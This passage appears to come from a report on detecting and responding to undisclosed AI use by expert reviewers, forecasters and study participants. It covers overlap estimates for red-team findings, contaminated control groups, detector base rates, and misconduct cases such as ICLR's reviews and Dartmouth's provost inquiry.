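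An experiment could rule out a shared news source as the reason forecasts resemble an assistant's advice. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave some forecasters an assistant designed to offer high-quality advice and others one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). If an organiser randomly assigned such assistants, any tendency of each group to lean towards its own assistant would have to come from the advice. This would measure how forecasters respond to an assistant they were openly given, not how many consult one in secret.

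### Estimating the faults that red teams missed

The overlap between two red teams' findings can indicate how many faults both teams missed, even though there is no later outcome to check the findings against. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose one team finds 40 faults in a system, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30 faults, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the faults, there are 60 in total:

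$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times30}{20}=60$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults each team found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together they found 50 different faults, so the organiser would expect about 10 more that neither team found.

The estimate assumes that one team's finding a fault does not make the other more likely to find it. Suppose the system has 120 faults, and the teams find 40 and 30 of them. If the teams were independent, they would share about 40 × 30/120, or 10. If both take ideas from the same model and this doubles the overlap to 20, the organiser will again estimate a total of 60. The teams have found 50 different faults between them, so the organiser will think 10 remain when there are 70. In general, multiplying the overlap by some factor divides the estimated total by the same factor.

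A high overlap does not prove that the teams shared a model, because some faults are easy for everyone to find. Suppose 40 of the 120 faults are easy, and the teams find 70% and 55% of them, but only 15% and 10% of the 80 hard ones. The teams still find 40 and 30 faults. Even if they work independently, both will find about 17 of the same faults, and the organiser will estimate 72 faults in total.

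To reduce the error, the organiser can ask likely models for test ideas and split the faults into those the ideas would expose and those they would not. In this invented example, the total is again 120.

| Faults | Found by team A | Found by team B | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed by the model's ideas | 24 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| All others | 16 | 12 | 2 | 96 |
| Both groups combined | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

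Separate estimates for the two groups of faults give 24 + 96, or 120, while the combined estimate is 60. The separate estimates are more accurate but less precise. If the teams had happened to share four of the other faults instead of two, the estimate for that group would have been 48 instead of 96, and if they had shared one, it would have been 192. The organiser also has to guess which ideas the teams got from their model.

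The organiser can also plant faults in the system before testing, which gives a check that does not depend on overlap. If the organiser hides 20 and the two teams together find eight, they have found 40%. If they found the same share of the real faults, the 50 real faults they found imply 125 in total. The 95% range is again wide, roughly 80 to 260, but even the low end is above 60, which would be a reason not to trust the overlap. The planted faults need to be about as hard to find as real ones, and some should be of kinds that models rarely suggest. Otherwise a team that relies on a model will look more thorough than it is.

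None of the studies in this section measured how often red teamers consult models or how much this increases the overlap between the faults that teams find, so the doubling above is only an assumption. An organiser could measure the increase by randomly assigning some teams a common model and others none, then comparing how many faults are shared by pairs of teams with the model and pairs without it.

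### Control groups that are not unaided

Hidden assistance can also distort research on AI. Many studies compare people given a model to a control group that is supposed to work without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contamination, in which control group members gain access to the AI tool, among the threats to such trials.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment that tried to measure undisclosed AI use in its control group. In that group, 31% left the experiment's web page during the task, compared with 19% of those who had an AI assistant. Leaving the page does not prove cheating, so the researchers looked for further signs. They found direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the control group. Another 7% had left the page and had sudden jumps in word count like those of participants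 who used the assistant. The total was 13%, with 11% among less educated participants and 15% among more educated ones. The true figure may be higher, because someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone would not have left the page.

The researchers estimate that AI use was still about 70 percentage points higher in the group with the assistant. Dividing the difference in average scores by 0.7 estimates the gain for people who used AI only because they were given it. If the group with the assistant scored 14 points higher, for example, that gain would be about 14/0.7, or 20 points. The researchers instead report the uncorrected difference and note that it is conservative, because AI use in the control group can only make the assistant look less helpful.

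In a test of whether a model is dangerous, the same bias understates the danger. Suppose 20% of novices can plan a hazardous laboratory procedure by themselves and 40% can with a model, a true increase of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses an equally capable model, its success rate rises to 25%. If only 80% of the other group uses the model provided, its rate falls to 36%. The measured increase is then 11 points, little more than half the true increase.

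*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, describes problems that could cause such a shortfall in the assisted group. Participants' results depend heavily on their skill with AI tools, and some may forget that they can also use the internet. Most people interviewed for the standard thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should already know how to use AI tools or be trained in them.

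Supervising participants in a room without phones or access to chatbots would prevent most hidden use, but the result could still be biased. According to the guidelines for randomised trials, people who know they lack a useful tool may become discouraged and try less hard, which exaggerates the model's benefit, or try harder to compensate, which hides it. Researchers should at least report signs of AI use in both groups, as the productivity study did, so that readers can judge how far the result might be wrong.

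The same problem affects human baselines, the scores researchers use to decide whether a model has reached human level. Suppose unaided experts score 60 on a test and a model scores 80. If 30% of the experts copy the model, their average rises to 66 and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. If the model had scored 40, the experts' average would have fallen to 54, and the gap would again be 14. Copying therefore makes a model look closer to human level than it is, whichever side is ahead. Experts who combine a model's answers with their own knowledge could outperform both the model and unaided experts.

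This makes the near-tie between bots and professionals on Metaculus harder to interpret, because the site's general rules would let the professionals use AI tools too. Such use would not explain why the bots caught up so quickly, but it may mean that the professionals' score doesn't measure how well people forecast unaided. New forecasts from superforecasters would answer Good Judgment's objection to the 2024 baseline, but only if the organisers can establish which forecasters worked without a model.

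## What should an institution do with a suspicion?

An organiser who finds a flagged text, a close match with a reference answer or a set of shared errors has to decide how to respond. Asking the expert a question or giving the judgment less weight requires little evidence, because a mistake does little harm. A sanction requires evidence about what that particular expert did, and the expert needs a chance to answer it.

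### From a flag to a probability

Suppose an institution runs a detector on 1,000 judgments. The detector catches 98% of the model-written ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, roughly what the best commercial detectors do when people use a model to polish their reviews. The probability that a flagged judgment is model-written then depends on the base rate, which is the share of the 1,000 judgments that are model-written.

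| Model-written judgments in the pool | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 490 | 15 | 97% |
| 200 (20%) | 196 | 24 | 89% |
| 50 (5%) | 49 | 28.5 | 63% |
| 10 (1%) | 9.8 | 29.7 | 25% |

The institution doesn't know the base rate, but it can estimate it from the share of judgments $f$ that the detector flags:

$$\text{base rate} \approx \frac{f-0.03}{0.98-0.03}$$

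If the detector flags 220 of the 1,000 judgments, an estimated 20% are model-written. The estimate is much less reliable when flags are few. Forty flags imply that about 1% are model-written, but if the detector's false positive rate is really 4%, a pool with no model-written judgments would also produce about 40 flags.

Most of the false flags come from polishing. If nobody had polished anything and the false positive rate were 0.1%, a flag would be right 91% of the time even at a base rate of 1%. An institution that permits polishing can therefore learn more from a flag if it asks experts beforehand whether they used a model for polishing.

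A base rate describes a group rather than any individual in it, so it is fairer to use the same one for everybody. In the Frontiers survey, researchers in China were more than twice as likely as those in North America to say they had used AI for peer review. An editor who set base rates by region from these figures would need less evidence to condemn a reviewer in China, purely because of how other people answered the survey.

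### Adding a second kind of evidence

In the pool with a 1% base rate, a flagged judgment has a 25% chance of being model-written. Suppose the institution then compares the flagged judgments with reference answers, using a test that catches 60% of model-written judgments and wrongly flags 2% of the others. This second test will flag about 5.9 of the 9.8 correctly flagged judgments and 0.6 of the 29.7 wrongly flagged ones. A judgment flagged by both tests is therefore 91% likely to be model-written, while one flagged only by the first is 12% likely to be.

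This calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. Two detectors that learned from similar examples of human and model prose probably don't, because the same plain, conventional style can mislead both. Suppose the second detector also flags 99% of the judgments that the first flagged correctly and 70% of those it flagged wrongly. The probability then rises only from 25% to 32%, whereas an institution that assumed independence would calculate 92%.

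The 70% is invented, but an institution can measure the real figure. It can run both detectors on reviews from before ChatGPT's release and count how many of the first detector's false positives the second also flags. If its rules let reviewers polish their writing with a language model, it should first have a model polish some of those old reviews.

For the same reason, three flagged reviews by one person are much weaker evidence than three independent findings. A planted marker or a saved prompt adds more than another flagged review.

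### Matching the response to the evidence

Let $h$ be the harm of acting against an innocent expert and $m$ the harm of failing to act against one who did use a model. Acting does more good than harm if the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds

$$\frac{h}{h+m}$$

If punishing an innocent expert is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the institution needs at least a 91% probability of guilt before it punishes anyone. A flag doesn't raise the probability that high, even when models wrote a fifth of the pool. But if asking an innocent expert a polite question does a tenth of the harm of leaving a real case unexamined, a 9% probability is enough to ask, and a single flag reaches that even at a base rate of 1%.

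An organiser who averages forecasts can also give suspect ones less weight. Suppose four of ten forecasters seem to have copied the same model, and that each forecaster's error and the model's error have a variance of 1. With equal weights, the average has an error variance of 0.22 if the four did copy and 0.10 if all ten worked independently. Halving the weight of the four changes these figures to 0.156 and 0.109. The possible reduction is much larger than the possible increase, so halving the weight lowers the expected error variance if the chance that the four copied is above about 13%.

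The organiser should announce such a rule before the forecasts arrive, since otherwise it could become an excuse to discount people who disagree. Lower weights work less well in peer review, because an editor may have only three reviews and one of them may decide whether the paper is accepted. Asking for another review is usually better.

### What conferences and misconduct boards have treated as proof

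On 19 November 2025, during reviewing for its 2026 conference, ICLR responded to complaints about papers and reviews generated by language models. It planned to use detectors only to choose cases for its area chairs to examine. Because detectors can be wrong, it promised to act against a paper only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. For reviews, it relied on the chairs' judgment and invited authors to send them evidence in confidence. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

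The chairs were therefore looking mainly for bad content. This protects honest reviewers whose style resembles a model's. But a competent review written by a model without disclosure would give a chair no bad content to find, even though it would break ICLR's disclosure rule and deprive the panel of an independent opinion as much as a bad review does. The chairs also had little time, since ICLR expected to act within one to two weeks and Pangram's detector flagged thousands of reviews. The announcement did not mention any way for an accused reviewer to reply.

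False references were also central to a complaint against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. According to PCh24.pl's *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026), the complainant told Sweden's National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct that six notes in her book *The AI Paradox* cited sources that did not exist, and that a model had generated some chapters. Dignum replied that software had converted her references incorrectly, and that she had used models to polish her English in at most 10% of the text. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that the board dismissed the case in September.

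A board can dismiss a complaint because the evidence is weak or the errors are too minor, so the dismissal alone does not establish that the board believed her explanation. The board can find misconduct even if the author doesn't admit using AI. Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis* reports that the same board found a researcher guilty over a thesis with 14 fabricated references, although the researcher denied using any AI tools. Denmark's misconduct board made its first such finding in May 2025, when it ruled that Hans Bonde had used generative AI to put fictitious passages and references into a manuscript, according to the University Post.

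Another Swedish case is closer to expert panels. Uppsala University had asked a professor at Lund to assess Martin Karlberg for a docentship, a senior academic title. Karlberg noticed that nine of the ten articles listed in the assessment were incorrect, and told the dean. Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026) reports the professor's explanation that they had experimented with AI to compare it with their own work and attached the wrong appendix by mistake. The misconduct board rejected Karlberg's report because the case did not concern research, and the dean said there was no clear procedure for it. The professor withdrew and gave up the fee, and a new expert reached the same favourable conclusion.

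Uppsala got a usable assessment without finding anyone guilty. Other institutions can do the same by deciding separately what to do about the judgment and what to do about the person. They can replace a doubtful judgment immediately and take longer over an accusation.

### Evidence about one person

Dartmouth College's inquiry into its provost, Santiago Schnell, began with detectors but did not rely on them. The case concerned published writing, not advice to a panel. *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (Hollingsworth, 2026) describes how the news outlet Semafor ran newspaper columns through a detector, which classed Schnell's column about AI cheating as entirely model-written. The student newspaper then tested his other work. The detector classed his writing from before ChatGPT as human but found high rates of AI use in recent pieces.

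Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) explains that the investigating committee concentrated on writings where the publisher had a rule on AI, records showed that Schnell had used AI, and his disclosure was missing or incomplete. The committee did not use an AI detector. Logs from the college's Claude account showed that Schnell had asked Claude to correct the files of a chemistry manuscript and to write a mock referee's report on it. He said he had relied on the journal's older instructions, but the committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. When he later told the journal that he had used ChatGPT, he did not mention Claude.

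This is far stronger evidence than a flag, because it shows what one person asked a model to do and which rule applied. It was available only because the college ran the account. Schnell did not hand over logs from his personal accounts, and an institution that consults outside experts will usually have no logs of its own.

Schnell resigned about a month after the inquiry began. His lawyer questioned the fairness of the process, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026). The committee wrote that Schnell had neither made himself available to discuss his use of AI at the time it requested nor suggested other times.

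Formal appeals take much longer. In a plagiarism case, the Swedish board found in April 2024 that a professor at Halmstad University had intentionally committed misconduct. The professor appealed to three courts in turn. The university did not ask a government disciplinary board to consider dismissing the professor until October 2025, after the decision had gained legal force, according to Halmstad University's *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board* (2025).

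A conference cannot wait eighteen months, but it can show reviewers the evidence, give them a week to respond, and have someone other than the accuser decide. After an earlier cheating scandal at Dartmouth, FIRE, a US civil liberties group, demanded that accused students have a full hearing, time to prepare and access to the evidence. It also argued that a school should fully understand what its software does before relying on it. For a detector, that would include knowing how often it flags permitted polishing.

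### Bans, polishing rules and disclosure

What counts as proof also depends on the rule. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. One reason was confidentiality, since a reviewer who uploads an application gives it to an outside company. Under a total ban, any genuine sign of model use is evidence of a violation.

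Rising workloads make such a ban harder to maintain. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for a single funding round, and more are expected. Each still gets three written critiques, but most committees now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications, down from about half. NIH will also consider funding applications in the middle third, which the committees do not discuss. Reviewers therefore have to defend their critiques to colleagues less often, and those with more applications to read have more reason to save time with a model.

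A rule like ICML's permissive one, which lets reviewers use a language model to polish their writing but not to help with the judgment, suits reviewers who need help with English. However, institutions cannot reliably enforce it with detectors, and many of ICML's reviewers admitted breaking it.

ICLR and PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints, require disclosure instead. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) requires reviewers to declare AI use if a model helped generate ideas or the overall structure, and forbids them from giving a model a whole preprint and publishing the review it produces. PREreview labels a declared review "AI-supported review", places it in the public domain, and does not add it to the reviewer's record in ORCID, a register of researchers' work. Failing to declare violates the code of conduct.

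PREreview doesn't require reviewers to disclose occasional polishing with AI, so that readers won't be biased against people who write in a second language. But reviewers who use AI to translate all their reviews or clean up their language must declare it, so the people who most need help with English may get the label anyway.

### Why experts hide their use

PREreview says it does not want its policy to be punitive, but a reviewer who discloses is certain to lose credit, while one who conceals is penalised only if caught. A purely self-interested reviewer will disclose only if

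$$\text{chance of being caught} \times \text{penalty} > \text{cost of disclosing}$$

ICML's markers seem to have caught about one in six of the reviewers who broke its ban. At that rate, the penalty has to be about six times as bad for a reviewer as the consequences of disclosure to deter concealment. An institution can raise the penalty, but making the consequences of disclosure milder also deters concealment, without hurting anyone who is wrongly accused.

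Fear for one's reputation is another harm. Politiken's *Ny bog fyrer op under ai-debat* (2026) reports that several Danish authors do not dare to discuss their use of AI for fear of being branded. They write books, so this is only indirect evidence about expert advisers. Karlberg thought a body that could review the case would have helped the Lund professor by making it easier to be open, accept the consequences and move on. Universitetsläraren quotes him as saying that the matter "will probably hang over them for years". The professor objected that such a body would end up examining every mistake people make in documents.

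Critics argue that bans increase concealment. A reviewer who would have admitted using a model under a disclosure rule has to hide it under a ban, and the editor then cannot tell which opinions may share a source.

Defenders of ICML's ban can reply that it reduced the use of models, as the conference's randomised comparison showed. Allowing some uses did not end rule-breaking either, and PREreview still finds reviews that seem to involve undeclared AI. Disclosure also comes too late to restore a judgment's independence.

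The defenders have better evidence on how much experts use models, because it comes from random assignment. Nobody has run a similar experiment on whether a ban makes experts less honest about the use that remains. An institution with a ban could reduce that risk by promising that if experts admit to using a model before a decision, their judgments will get less weight in the average but they will face no sanction.

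### Panels that stay independent without catching anyone

An organiser can also reduce the damage from hidden assistance by collecting a sealed judgment from each expert before letting the experts consult a model and submit a second one. In the earlier example of ten experts who each give a model half the weight, averaging the sealed judgments instead of the revised ones would cut the error variance by nearly two thirds.

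The second judgments are still useful, because a model can point out a slip. The difference between an expert's two answers also shows how far the model moved them, which an organiser otherwise has to infer. Researchers have tested this sequence, for example with physicians who consulted CORA. Their experiments did not test whether experts would secretly consult a model before sealing their first answer. A short supervised session would make secret consultation harder.

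The organiser can supply a model's assessment and label it, as AAAI-26 did for nearly 23,000 papers. Of these designs, this one has had the largest trial, but the trial did not measure whether reviewers became less likely to consult models in private.

A record of which model each expert used would let the organiser adjust the weights without guessing. If four of ten forecasters report that they copied the same model, giving each of the four a quarter of the normal weight lowers the error variance from 0.22 to 0.143, the same as for seven independent judges. Such a record is still a proposal, and it would work only if experts lost nothing by answering honestly. Advisory bodies have begun to write their own rules on AI. Dignum notes in *Thinking in Public* that the European Union's Scientific Advice Mechanism has published guidelines on its use of the technology.

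Live questioning is routine in grant committees, but its value for protecting independence is untested. It may encourage experts to think a judgment through before submitting it, because they will have to defend it. The questions should come before the experts hear one another's views, or the discussion will make their errors more alike.

Paying experts for their time to reduce hidden assistance is also only a proposal. It addresses workload, which ICML's reviewers gave as a reason for breaking the rules. Payment alone is not enough, since Deloitte's staff and many online workers used models on paid tasks. A conference could test the proposal by paying a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and giving them fewer papers, then comparing how often planted markers appear in the two groups' reviews.
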